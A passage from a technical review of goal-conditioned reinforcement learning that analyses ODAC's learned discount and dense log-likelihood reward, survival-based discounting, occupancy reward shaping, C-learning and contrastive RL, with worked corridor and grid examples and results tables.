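- soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularized algorithm, with a hand-written reward.

ODAC learned faster than nearly all of them on every task and often ended far closer to the goal. The only exception was the hand-written reward, which learned slightly faster at first on the two-dimensional task. That reward was just the distance to the goal on four of the six tasks, so ODAC's lead over it doesn't show that ODAC would beat a carefully designed reward.

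Part of ODAC's advantage came from the single distant goal. In a further test on Fetch, one of the pushing tasks, the agent instead pursued goals drawn uniformly from all reachable ones. UVD then did about as well as ODAC, and both beat the other methods. The paper suggests that varied goals act as a curriculum, with easy goals preparing the agent for hard ones.

To test the learned discount, the paper compared ODAC with a version that fixed the discount at 0.99. The table shows the final distance to the goal as a percentage of the initial distance, with standard errors in parentheses.

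| Task | Learned clock | Fixed clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 1.7 (1.20) | 1.0 (0.24) |
| Ant | 9 (0.48) | 12 (0.41) |
| Sawyer Push | 35 (2.7) | 37 (1.5) |
| Fetch Push | 19 (6) | 53 (13) |
| Window | 5.4 (0.62) | 7.9 (0.71) |
| Faucet | 13 (4.2) | 37 (8.3) |

The learned clock made a large difference on Fetch and Faucet and a smaller but fairly clear one on Ant and Window. On the other two tasks, the differences were well within the noise. There were only four seeds, but the results overall favor the learned clock.

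The reason for the improvement is less clear. A longer horizon cannot explain it, because survival could never exceed 0.99. The learned discount must have helped by shortening the horizon in some states, or by increasing the weight on the goal likelihood there. A lower constant discount, such as 0.95, would do both in every state. The paper does not report results for one, so we cannot tell whether the agent benefited from a discount that depends on the state or simply from a lower one.

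Another comparison tested whether the dynamics model would be more useful for planning. The alternative method used the same model both to compute rewards and to generate imagined one-step transitions for training. It made almost no progress on five of the six tasks, ending at 96% or more of the initial distance. ODAC ended at 4.4% on Window, 12% on Fetch and 14% on Faucet, but at 58% on Sawyer Push. On Ant it averaged 33% with a standard error of 27, compared with 9% in the table above. Both methods made four updates per step here instead of one, so these results are not directly comparable with those in the table. They suggest that a model too inaccurate for planning can still supply a useful reward.

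### Caution or giving up

In one example run, the ant's survival probability dropped as it fell over, and it could not get up. Rudner and colleagues describe this as a discount factor that automatically ends the episode when the agent reaches an irrecoverable state.

The formula compares only the current move with the future, so a low survival probability marks the moment when things get worse, not every dangerous or hopeless state. Suppose γ = 0.99, and log p(g | s, a) is −5 as the ant starts to fall and −50 on every later move. When the fall starts, the future is much worse than the present, so the survival probability drops to almost zero. Once the ant is on the ground, the future is just as bad as the present, and the survival probability should return to 0.99.

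The drop also makes falling less costly to the agent. With the fixed clock, the value at the start of the fall is

0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × (−50) = −49.55

With the optimal clock it is −5 + log 0.01 = −9.6, because the clock can stop before the worst part. This is the correct log occupancy, since the prior clock has a 1% chance of stopping after the current move and nearly all the agent's remaining chance of success comes from that case. The fixed clock exaggerated the damage by averaging logarithms. But the learned clock also makes the ant less cautious about falling than the fixed clock does, which is a drawback if the designer wants it to be especially careful.

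The same reasoning applies at the goal. Ignoring action costs, the optimal clock keeps Q from falling more than 4.6 below log p(g | s, a), whatever happens later. A robot that touches the goal and drives away therefore loses at most 4.6. That is very little when missing the goal by a centimeter changes the log-likelihood by a thousand, as it does in some of ODAC's models. With such sharp likelihoods and no rescaling, the agent has a strong reason to reach the goal exactly but little reason to stay there.

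"Giving up" is a better description when the critic is wrong. Suppose an agent must first move away from the goal to get around an obstacle. Its current log-likelihood is −10, and the critic, which has not yet learned the detour, values the next state at −20. Survival is then σ(−20 + 10 + 4.6), or about 0.005. If the critic later raises its estimate for the next state to −18, the value of the current move rises by only 0.03, compared with 1.98 under the fixed clock. Learning that the detour works therefore has little effect on the values of earlier states until the next state's value approaches −14.6, where survival is one half. The 2D task has such a detour and was the only task where the fixed clock had the better average, but the difference is too noisy to confirm this explanation.

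### Survival probabilities in later work

A discount that varies with the state is much easier to handle than one that varies with time. A time-varying discount can reverse the agent's preferences, as hyperbolic discounting does. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) models the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game, and shows that computing an equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that the worst cases take exponential time. When the discount depends only on the state and action, each state has the same value no matter when the agent reaches it, so plans stay consistent and the simple recursion still works.

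Later methods with state-dependent survival differ from ODAC in where the probability comes from and what happens when the clock stops.

| Method | Source of the survival probability | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ODAC | Critic and goal likelihood | The observer checks for the goal |
| *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* | Observed interruptions | The agent loses later rewards |
| Stochastic decision horizons | Violation signals from the designer | The agent loses current and later rewards |

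*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that someone else can interrupt, such as a self-driving car with an uneasy passenger. Each action adds a hidden cost, and the chance of interruption is a sigmoid of the accumulated cost. The agent estimates these costs from when it is and isn't interrupted, and uses its estimated chance of not being interrupted as the discount factor. Since this chance depends on past actions, the method adds the accumulated cost to the state.

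In a driving game, the researchers trained a model of human interruptions on 512 examples from five people. The agent's average reward was 8.3 with the learned discount and 5.9 without it. In a version of the video game Breakout, the corresponding rewards were 8.2 and 0.5. These results are easier to interpret than ODAC's because one can check the estimated survival probability against actual interruptions, whereas ODAC's stop probability is part of an approximation and has no observable counterpart.

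Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the clock to enforce limits, such as a maximum force on a joint. At each step, signals c measure how far the agent exceeds its limits, and the continuation probability is

α(s, a) = exp(−λ Σ c)

where λ sets the severity. The method multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.2, a total violation of 1 cuts the current reward by 18% and lowers survival to 0.81.

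Under stochastic decision horizons, a low survival probability is a penalty because the agent receives nothing once the process stops. The theory assumes rewards of at least zero, so stopping never helps. If rewards could be negative, the agent might deliberately violate a constraint to escape them. In ODAC, a low survival probability limits the damage from a bad future, because the agent receives the current log-likelihood when the process stops, and this may be better than anything that would follow. Adding a constant to every reward under stochastic decision horizons also changes the objective, because it rewards the agent for surviving. In ODAC, adding a constant to every log-likelihood raises all values equally and leaves the policy unchanged.

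Milosevic and colleagues also ask whether action costs should end when the clock stops. They derive one algorithm in which the costs end, as in ODAC's objective, and another in which only the rewards end and the costs continue at the ordinary discount. They tested the second on a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, with limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. It matched human walking about as well as a specialized method, at roughly 63–65% of the gait cycle, and reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

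The method discourages violations but does not prevent all of them. On some safety benchmarks that set a budget for total violations, it either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. The designer must also supply the violation signals and their limits. The paper leaves learning the continuation probability to future work.

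## Where the dense reward comes from

ODAC gives the agent a reward based on a log-likelihood at every step, whether or not it reaches the goal. Rudner and colleagues count this dense reward among the main benefits of inference and write that it "removes the need to choose arbitrary thresholds or distance metrics". The method removes the threshold, but the model that estimates the likelihood reintroduces a distance metric.

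### The exact likelihood is usually sparse

If every action on a grid has exactly its intended effect, the one-step goal likelihood is 1 for a move that lands on the goal and 0 for every other move, so its logarithm is either 0 or minus infinity. With a fixed clock, every policy then has a value of minus infinity if the goal is more than one move away, as in the earlier corridor without randomness.

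A clock that can wait avoids this but doesn't make the reward more informative. While the likelihood is zero, the optimal stop probability is also zero, and the reward is only the penalty for departing from the prior clock, log γ. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.105 on every move that doesn't reach the goal. This is the usual sparse reward of −1 per step in different units, so exact inference would give an agent in the bit-flipping problem no more guidance than the sparse reward did.

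Noise can make the likelihood positive everywhere. In the three-cell corridor, slips keep the log-likelihood at −2.30 or above. If the slip probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the reward in cell 0 would be −6.9, and without slips it would be minus infinity. But a reward that is finite everywhere can still fail to distinguish between actions. In cell 0, for example, moving left and moving right have the same likelihood.

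Rudner and colleagues illustrate their dense reward on the 8 × 8 grid mentioned earlier. The agent moves at most one cell at a time, so from most cells the true likelihood of reaching the goal in one step is zero. The reward is finite only because the agent's model starts by giving all 64 cells equal probability and moves 1% of the way toward the true dynamics in each iteration. The agent solves the task within 100 iterations, and at that point the initial uniform distribution still makes up 37% of the model. The model's likelihood of reaching the goal in one step from a distant cell is then 0.37/64, or about 0.0057, and its logarithm is −5.2.

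This number is the same for every cell more than one move from the goal, so any differences in reward between these cells come from the stop probability, which depends on the critic. With the demonstration's prior survival probability of 0.5, the reward in a distant cell is −2.6 if the critic values the next state at −5.2, and about −0.7 if it values the next state at −2. The reward is higher along a good route because the critic has already learned higher values for the states on it.

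### The noise model as a hidden metric

For the robot tasks, ODAC uses a neural network to predict the next state and assumes a shape for the errors around that prediction. Let μ be the predicted next state. If the errors are Gaussian with the same width σ in each of n coordinates, then

log p(g | s, a) = −‖g − μ‖² / (2σ²) − n log σ − (n/2) log 2π

Apart from constants, this is minus the squared distance between the goal and the predicted next state. ODAC mostly uses a Laplace distribution, which gives

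log p(g | s, a) = −Σ |gᵢ − μᵢ| / bᵢ − Σ log(2bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the scale of the errors in coordinate i. This is minus a weighted sum of coordinate differences. Other distributions would give other distances. The table shows how much the log-likelihood falls, compared with a perfect prediction of the goal, when there is one coordinate and the scale is 1.

| Error distribution | Miss by 1 | Miss by 2 | Miss by 10 |
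|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| Laplace | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Data can show which distribution best fits the model's ordinary prediction errors. But far from the goal, the reward depends on the likelihood of enormous errors, which nobody observes. In the 2D navigation task, a move covers at most 0.2 units in each direction, and the researchers add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A goal one unit away from the predicted next position is 50 standard deviations away. The reward there comes entirely from the formula for the tail. (In this task a Gaussian tail is correct, at least away from walls, because the researchers chose the noise.)

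The reward also depends on the model's width σ, which is learned in the 2D task, where the model is Gaussian. In one training run, the reward in a far corner fell from −1.6 to −107. Rudner and colleagues present this as the reward adapting to the agent's progress, though a model that simply became more confident would have a similar effect, since halving σ quadruples the distance penalty.

The choice of coordinates also affects the metric. The ant's goal consists of its position, orientation and eight joint angles, and the model uses the same width for all of them. A position error of one meter therefore carries the same penalty as an error of 0.125 radians, about 7 degrees, in every joint. The orientation is a quaternion, four numbers that represent a rotation. Reversing the sign of all four gives the same rotation, but the coordinate differences between the two versions add up to at least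 2, so the ant could have exactly the right orientation and still receive a large penalty.

In Sawyer Push, a robot hand must push a puck across a table, and the goal gives positions for both. The hand starts 25 cm from its goal and the puck 35 cm from its own, for a total of 60 cm, with distances measured as sums of coordinate differences. The agent can remove 25 cm by moving the hand to its goal and ignoring the puck. To push the puck, it must first move the hand about 20 cm forward, which raises the total to about 80 cm. The dense reward therefore discourages this first movement, which may be one reason ODAC ended farther from the goal on this task, relative to the starting distance, than on any other.

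The window and faucet tasks have a more helpful goal. The researchers set the hand's goal to the starting position of the window or faucet handle, so the reward draws the hand toward the object it has to move. This guidance comes from the researchers' choice of goal.

### Changing units and changing models

A common objection to distance rewards is that they depend on units. With a true log-density, changing units only adds the same constant for every state and action. Suppose a goal is 0.5 meters from the prediction and the Laplace scale is 0.1 meters. The log-density is −5 − log 0.2 = −3.39. In centimeters, the distance is 50 and the scale is 10, so the log-density is −5 − log 20 = −8.00, which is lower by log 100.

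The same holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates h. The log-density changes by −log |det h′(g)|, which depends on the goal but not on what the agent does. Such a constant changes every policy's value equally, so the best policy stays the same. (This assumes that the process continues after the agent reaches the goal. If a programmer ends each episode on arrival, adding a constant to the reward can make the agent hurry to the goal or avoid it.)

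This only works if the distribution changes along with the units, and ODAC's fixed width of 0.00001 does not. If a programmer switched the ant's joint angles from radians to degrees without changing the width, errors in joint angle would count 57 times as much relative to errors in position. This would change the model and could lead to a different policy.

Changing the type of distribution can also change the policy. Suppose an agent can leave an object either 3 cm from the goal in both coordinates, or 5 cm away in one coordinate and exactly right in the other. Under a Laplace model, the reward depends on the sum of the absolute errors, so the second outcome is better (5 versus 3 + 3 = 6). Under a Gaussian model, it depends on the sum of the squared errors, so the first is better (9 + 9 = 18 versus 25). Both models use the same coordinates and weight them equally, so a change of units can't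 explain the difference.

### Replacing the learned model with a fixed one

Rudner and colleagues tested how much the learned model contributes by replacing it with a Laplace distribution of fixed width, centered on the current state. This model predicts that the agent will stay where it is, whatever action it takes. Its log-likelihood is minus the distance from the current state to the goal, plus a constant. The table shows the final distance as a percentage of the initial distance, with standard errors in parentheses. Both versions use the learned clock.

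| Task | Learned model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 1.7 (1.20) | 1.2 (0.14) |
| Ant | 9 (0.48) | 11 (0.57) |
| Sawyer Push | 35 (2.7) | 34 (1.5) |
| Fetch Push | 19 (6) | 15 (3) |
| Window | 5.4 (0.62) | 5.0 (0.62) |
| Faucet | 13 (4.2) | 15 (3.3) |

The learned model was clearly better than the fixed one only on Ant, and not by much. Learning the clock mattered far more. With the fixed model, replacing the learned clock with a fixed one raised the final distance from 15 to 66 on Fetch and from 15 to 38 on Faucet.

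There is a simple reason to expect the two models to perform alike. As noted earlier, the "learned" model for the ant and the Sawyer arm also has a fixed width, so the network learns only the center. Let f(s) be minus the distance from state s to the goal. If the world is deterministic and the network predicts well, the learned model pays f(sₜ₊₁) for the move from sₜ, while the fixed model pays f(sₜ). With a fixed discount,

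f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + ... = f(s₀) + γ [f(s₁) + γf(s₂) + ...]

The left side is the return under the fixed model, and the brackets contain the return under the learned model. Since f(s₀) does not depend on the policy, both rewards rank policies in the same order. The factor γ only slightly changes how the reward is weighted against the action cost. The learned clock makes the argument inexact, but the two rewards still differ by only one move.

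Rudner and colleagues conclude that ODAC is not sensitive to the accuracy of its model, because the log-likelihood only has to be "well shaped", and it usually is with common models. For linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, for example, the reward is quadratic and the objective is easy to optimize. They add that a more expressive model could tighten the variational bound but give a worse policy, if its log-density provided less useful guidance.

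A skeptic would say that the last point undermines most of the claim. If a more accurate likelihood can produce a worse agent, then the reward is useful because of its shape, which the designer chose along with the noise model. With a fixed model and a fixed clock, ODAC is essentially soft actor-critic with hindsight relabelling and a reward equal to the negative distance to the goal, which anyone could write without using inference.

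The skeptical reading fits the evidence better. The ablation compares two versions of nearly the same metric, so it can't show that the metric is unimportant. The method still saves some work, because the designer makes one generic choice of noise model instead of writing a new reward for each task, and doesn't have to set a tolerance around the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

There is an older way to add guidance that does not change which policy is best. Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, credit it to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proposed it in 1999. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this bonus to the original reward on each move from s to s′:

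γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Over a whole trajectory, nearly everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ... = −Φ(s₀)

As long as Φ is bounded, the last term vanishes and the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore cannot change the optimal policy, though a bad potential can slow learning.

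A log-likelihood reward depends on the distance itself rather than the change in distance, so its terms do not cancel, and it replaces the goal reward rather than adding to it. The agent therefore minimizes its average distance from the goal at the stopping time, which can conflict with reaching the goal.

Suppose an agent on a grid is two cells to the left of its goal, with a wall between them. To get around the wall, it must go up four cells, right two and down four. If it takes this detour, it reaches the goal on move 10 and stays there. If it waits by the wall, it never reaches the goal, but its distance stays at 2. The table leaves out penalties on actions and assumes a model that predicts every move correctly. Under these assumptions, a Laplace model penalizes the average coordinate distance, and a Gaussian model penalizes the average squared distance.

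| γ | Occupancy with detour | Average coordinate distance with detour (waiting: 2) | Average squared distance with detour (waiting: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 2.36 | 6.50 |
| 0.93 | 0.52 | 1.83 | 5.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

Waiting always has an occupancy of zero, so an agent meant to be at the goal should take the detour. At γ = 0.90, the agent waits under both models. At γ = 0.93, it takes the detour under the Laplace model but waits under the Gaussian model. It takes the detour under both models only at γ = 0.99, the value in ODAC's robot experiments. With potential-based shaping, the agent would take the detour in all three cases, whatever the potential.

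Averaging logarithms over stopping times again causes part of the problem. If the noise were narrow and the stopping time could be delayed until the agent arrived, the detour would score higher in every row, but ODAC's limit on survival prevents that delay.

### Rewards from a learned occupancy model

Venugopal and colleagues get a dense reward from the whole distribution of future states instead of from the next state alone. Their method, occupancy reward shaping, is for offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A sparse reward is a particular problem in long tasks. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, states 1,000 and 999 steps from the goal both have values of about −100 and differ by only 0.00004, so a small error in the critic can easily reverse their order.

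The method has three stages:

1. Train a generative model of occupancy under the policy that produced the data. The model uses flow matching, which learns a velocity field that carries random noise to realistic future states. Its training loss follows the occupancy recursion.
2. Turn the model into a reward. For a given goal, the ideal reward is minus the expected squared distance between the goal and a future state drawn from the occupancy.
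3. Train a policy on this reward with a standard offline algorithm.

Sampling many future states in stage 2 would be slow, so the method instead measures how far the learned velocities are from those that would carry the noise straight to the goal. Venugopal and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance is at most a constant times this error.

The ideal reward also obeys a recursion. If D(s, a) is the expected squared distance and the dynamics are deterministic, then

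D(s, a) = (1−γ) ‖s′ − g‖² + γ E[D(s′, a′)]

with a′ drawn from the policy that produced the data. This is the recursion for the fixed-discount value of a Gaussian log-likelihood reward, apart from sign, scale and constants. Occupancy reward shaping computes the value of a distance reward under the old policy, and then uses this value as the reward for a new policy. It still relies on a Euclidean metric, but it combines the metric with information about where the recorded trajectories went.

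This information can get the agent around a wall. In the grid example with γ = 0.9, suppose the recorded trajectories take the detour. At the top of the wall, the squared distance to the goal has risen from 4 to 20, but D has fallen from 6.50 to 4.23, because the trajectories that pass this point soon reach the goal. The discounted total of D is 27 for the detour and 63 for pushing against the wall forever, so the new agent takes the detour.

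The second summation is necessary. At the start, D is 6.25 for pushing against the wall once and 6.50 for going up, so an agent that used the reward itself as its Q-function would choose the wall. Venugopal and colleagues tested this shortcut on a task with several household objects, and it did worse than the full method.

### What the guarantee assumes

Venugopal and colleagues state that their reward provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Despite the word "shaping" in its name, the method replaces the sparse reward and does not use a difference of potentials, so it can't rely on the cancellation above. The proof instead assumes that:

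- the dynamics are deterministic;
- from every state, some action brings the agent one step closer to the goal;
- a state that needs more steps to reach the goal is also farther away in Euclidean distance;
- the policy that produced the data keeps states in order, so that a state one step closer to the goal never leads to a successor that needs more steps.

The third assumption is very strong because, as written, it requires all states that are the same number of steps from the goal to have the same squared distance to it. Even an empty grid violates this. A cell two to the right of the goal and a cell diagonally adjacent to it are both two moves away, but their squared distances are 4 and 2. A maze violates the assumption much more seriously. Where the assumption holds, an agent could find the shortest path without an occupancy model by always choosing the move that brings it nearest to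 the goal.

The theorem also applies to the exact expected distance, while the algorithm uses an upper bound, which may rank actions in a different order. For a more general guarantee, a designer could keep the sparse reward and use the negative of D averaged over actions as the potential.

### The 2026 experiments

Venugopal and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight seeds, for six of the datasets and the mean over all 13. The method in the sparse-reward column uses the same underlying algorithm as occupancy reward shaping. Go-Fresh also learns a dense reward, by searching for shortest paths on a graph of recorded states. HIQL uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them.

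| Dataset | Sparse reward | Go-Fresh | HIQL | Occupancy reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in giant maze | 0 | 30 | 72 | 56 |
| Ant in large maze, random exploration data | 1 | 38 | 0 | 22 |
| Three cubes | 7 | 18 | 3 | 37 |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 26 | 74 | 7 | 70 |
| Scene with several objects | 51 | 56 | 38 | 80 |
| 4 × 6 button puzzle, noisy data | 18 | 19 | 2 | 19 |
| Mean of all 13 | 20.0 | 35.8 | 20.0 | 44.2 |

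The dense reward more than doubled the mean success rate of the underlying algorithm. It was not the best method on every task, and it made almost no difference on the noisy 4 × 6 puzzle. The maze results are especially informative because the theorem doesn't cover mazes.

The method removes the hand-written reward but still needs a good deal of tuning, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers chose several settings separately for each dataset, including the scale of the reward, while the sparse-reward baseline used the benchmark's published settings. One of these settings controls how strongly the algorithm favors the best outcomes in the data. As it increased from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.9, success in the giant maze fell from 56% to 15% to 1%, while success with three cubes rose from 4% to 27% to 37%.

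Venugopal and colleagues also applied the method to controlling plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. They used data from a real reactor but evaluated the policies in a learned simulator because they could not get time on the reactor. Occupancy reward shaping had the best average on two of the three tasks and was a close second on the third, but its lead was larger than the noise on at most one task. The evaluation measured the distance between the plasma's state and the target, which closely resembles what the reward already penalizes.

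The researchers also tried the plain distance to the goal as the reward on OGBench. It did worse than the sparse reward, whereas in ODAC's ablation a plain distance did about as well as the learned model. ODAC's episodes lasted at most 100 steps, while some OGBench tasks take up to 2,000. A straight line to the goal is often a good guide over short distances with few obstacles, but usually not in a long maze, where the agent benefits from knowing where past trajectories led.

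## Estimating occupancy by telling future states from random ones

Occupancy reward shaping models the whole distribution of future states, but an agent with a goal only needs to know which action makes the goal more likely. A classifier can learn this by distinguishing states that followed an action from states picked at random.

### Why a classifier can replace a density model

A density model must spread a total probability of 1 over all possible states. This is manageable if the state is a position on a table, but hard if it is a 64 × 64 color camera image, which has 12,288 numbers. A classifier instead takes one candidate state at a time and outputs a single probability.

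Suppose someone flips a fair coin after the agent takes action a in state s. On heads, they draw a state g from the occupancy M(g | s, a). On tails, they draw g from p(g), the distribution of states in the data as a whole. The classifier C(s, a, g) sees g and estimates the probability of heads. By Bayes' rule, the best possible answer is

C(s, a, g) = M(g | s, a) / (M(g | s, a) + p(g))

Ordinary training leads to this answer. It maximizes the average of log C on heads and log(1−C) on tails, so a particular g contributes M log C + p log(1−C), up to a constant factor. The derivative with respect to C is zero when M/C = p/(1−C), or

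C / (1−C) = M(g | s, a) / p(g)

Multiplying the classifier's odds by p(g) therefore gives the occupancy. The agent can skip this multiplication when choosing an action because p(g) is the same for every action. The random states can also come from another distribution, as in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as long as it covers the states the agent might reach.

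The exact ratio does not depend on a metric over states, because changing units or coordinates multiplies the densities M and p by the same factor, which cancels. The neural network can still introduce a metric when it estimates the ratio for combinations of states and goals it has not seen.

In their contrastive-learning paper, Eysenbach and colleagues compared a classifier with a density model on a task where a robot arm pushes an object. They varied how many coordinates of the final state the goal specified, from one to seven. The classifier's advantage appeared at four coordinates. The density model did better on a maze task whose goal was only a two-dimensional position.

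### C-learning

C-learning (Eysenbach et al., 2020) trains this classifier in one of two ways. The Monte Carlo version draws future states from stored trajectories, with the geometric sampling described earlier, as positive examples and uses random states from the data as negative examples. Training raises log C on the positive examples and log(1−C) on the negative ones.

This estimates the occupancy of whichever policy collected the data. To evaluate a different policy, the bootstrapped version uses the occupancy recursion. A draw from M(· | s, a) is the next state s′ with probability 1−γ, and otherwise a draw from M(· | s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy under study would take in s′. The data contain s′ but no draws from M(· | s′, a′). C-learning replaces these with random states g and gives each one an importance weight:

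w = M(g | s′, a′) / p(g) = C(s′, a′, g) / (1 − C(s′, a′, g))

If g is three times as common in the future of (s′, a′) as in the data, it counts as three positive examples. The classifier itself supplies the weight, which the algorithm treats as a constant when it computes gradients. For each transition and random state, the quantity to maximize is

(1−γ) log C(s, a, s′) + γw log C(s, a, g) + log(1 − C(s, a, g))

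The random state is therefore both a positive example with weight γw and a negative example with weight 1. This is the same as giving it the label γw/(1+γw) and a total weight of 1+γw.

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the data cover all cells equally, so p(g) = 1/3, and the policy under study always goes right. For a transition from cell 0 to cell 1, with cell 2 as the random state, the occupancy of cell 2 from cell 1 is 0.737, so w is 2.21. The label is 0.67, with a weight of 2.99.

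Once training converges, the odds satisfy

C/(1−C) = (1−γ) p(g | s, a) / p(g) + γ E[C′/(1−C′)]

where C′ is the classifier's output for s′, a′ and g. This is the occupancy recursion divided by p(g). C-learning therefore solves the problem whose reward is proportional to the one-step goal likelihood, without estimating that likelihood. It needs no noise model, and so avoids ODAC's dependence on the shape of the model's tails. The paper proves convergence for a finite world in which the classifier is a table with one entry for every state, action and goal. It also proves that repeatedly switching to the action with the highest odds leads to the optimal policy.

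With a goal-conditioned policy, the random state g is also the goal given to the policy when it chooses a′. The odds then describe how likely the policy is to be at g when g is its goal.

In practice the weights grew large, probably because the classifier was overconfident, so the researchers capped them at 2 for most tasks and at 50 for the others. Correct weights can exceed these caps. The correct weight in the corridor is 2.21, and with 10,000 equally common states, a policy that could stay at the goal would have a weight near 10,000. The researchers interpret the cap as a limit on the planning horizon and suggest 1/(1−γ) as a default. In later ablations, the exact cap mattered little. On two of the robot-arm tasks, the researchers combined the bootstrapped objective with the Monte Carlo one, which adds some bias but reduces the variance of the weights.

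Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks. It was competitive with earlier goal-reaching methods on all of them and clearly better on those where a robot arm had to move an object. The results were most sensitive to the discount factor, which the researchers tuned for each task. They used 0.99 on five tasks, 0.9 on one, 0.7 for a hand that manipulates a pen, and 0.3 for a hand that must reach a given pose. With γ = 0.3, the sampled future state is 1.4 moves ahead on average, but the evaluation on the pose task measured the distance to the goal at the end of a 50-step episode. The best discount for training was therefore very different from the one that would describe the task.

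### What Q-learning with relabelling estimates

C-learning resembles a common form of Q-learning with hindsight relabelling. For a fraction 1−λ of the training examples, the Q-learning algorithm uses the next state as the goal and sets the target to 1. For the rest, it uses a random goal and sets the target to γQ(s′, a′, g). Eysenbach and colleagues argue that the resulting Q-function is neither a return nor a density. The true return of the indicator reward is zero in a noisy continuous world, but the learned values are positive. The learned values also never exceed 1, while a density can be arbitrarily large.

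The problem also occurs in finite worlds. (The calculation here is the author's own, because the paper's worked examples contain algebra mistakes.) For a given s, a and g, training settles at the weighted average of the two kinds of target:

Q(s, a, g) = [(1−λ) p(g | s, a) + λ p(g) γ E[Q(s′, a′, g)]] / [(1−λ) p(g | s, a) + λ p(g)]

The next table gives the values in the corridor for always going right, with cell 2 as the goal and p(g) = 1/3.

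| Quantity | From cell 0 | From cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.667 | 0.737 |
| First-hitting probability | 0.874 | 0.966 |
| Relabelled Q, 50% random goals | 0.889 | 0.958 |
| Relabelled Q, 95% random goals | 0.488 | 0.538 |

The learned values depend heavily on λ, even though the agent and the corridor stay the same. With 50% random goals, the values happen to be close to the first-hitting probabilities, but with 95% they are far below.

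The paper predicts the best value of λ by comparing the two algorithms' weights. C-learning gives the next state a weight of 1−γ and a random state a weight of 1+γw. The average of w over random states is exactly 1, because the occupancies of all states add up to 1. Replacing w by this average gives weights of 1−γ and 1+γ, so the fraction of random goals should be

λ = (1+γ) / 2

This share of random goals is 95% for γ = 0.9 and 99.5% for γ = 0.99. In the corridor, the values at 95% are about 27% too low, but by nearly the same factor in both cells. The ratio of the value in cell 0 to the value in cell 1 is 0.907, compared with a true ratio of 0.905. With 50% random goals, the ratio is 0.928.

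Eysenbach and colleagues tested the prediction on a 5 × 5 grid with noisy observations, where they could calculate the true density. They trained Q-learning with different values of λ, using five random seeds for each. Its predictions added up to less than 1, especially when λ was large, and the researchers rescaled them to add up to 1 before measuring the error. The best λ was close to the predicted value for a wide range of discount factors. When λ was too high or too low, Q-learning was less accurate than a uniform distribution. C-learning was more accurate than Q-learning, even when Q-learning used the best λ.

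These results partly explain why relabelling works. With a well-chosen λ, Q-learning approximates the shape of the occupancy, which is often enough to choose good actions. But no single λ is right for every goal, because w depends on the goal.

### Contrastive RL

Contrastive RL drops the bootstrapping and returns to sampled future states. Eysenbach and colleagues use a critic that is the inner product of two learned vectors:

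f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀ ψ(g)

One neural network computes φ from the state and action, and another computes ψ from the goal. In most of the experiments, each vector has 64 entries. The probability that g is a future state is σ(f), so f is the log-odds. For a future state g⁺ and a random state g⁻, training maximizes

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

This is the objective of Monte Carlo C-learning with C = σ(f). The optimal critic is therefore

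f(s, a, g) = log [M(g | s, a) / p(g)]

The inner product reduces the computation needed for training. From a batch of 256 state-action pairs, each with one future state, the algorithm computes 256 vectors of each kind and takes their inner products to score all 65,536 combinations. Each pair's own future state is its positive example, and the other 255 are negatives. Having 255 times as many negatives as positives lowers the optimal critic by log 255, or about 5.5, for every action and goal, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

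The actor is a policy network that takes a state and a goal and learns to choose actions with a high f(s, a, g). Since p(g) does not depend on the action, this maximizes the log occupancy. On image tasks, the policy also receives a bonus for randomness. If this bonus had a weight of 1, the best policy would choose actions with probability proportional to M(g | s, a). This distribution is the posterior over actions after conditioning on success once under a uniform prior policy.

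ODAC also uses the log-likelihood of reaching the goal, but as a reward for each step, which the agent must add up. In contrastive RL, the log-likelihood covers the whole future, so it is already the value of an action and can distinguish between actions many moves before the agent reaches the goal. It also avoids the earlier problem with gambles, because it is the logarithm of the occupancy itself.

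If no stored trajectory leads from a state near s to one near g, there are no positive examples for that combination, and the critic's value comes entirely from how the networks generalize.

### Whose occupancy the critic estimates

Suppose an agent collects data in the corridor by moving left or right at random. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each cell, so p(g) = 1/3. With cell 2 as the goal, the optimal critic has these values:

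| Current cell | Action | Critic | Implied occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | −0.135 | 0.291 |
| 0 | right | −0.055 | 0.316 |
| 1 | left | −0.135 | 0.291 |
| 1 | right | 0.165 | 0.393 |

The critic ranks the actions correctly, and an actor that maximizes it always goes right, including in cell 2. But the critic's implied occupancies are the ones found earlier for an agent that moves at random after its first move, as the agent in the data did. For going right from cell 0, the implied occupancy is 0.316, compared with 0.667 for an agent that always goes right.

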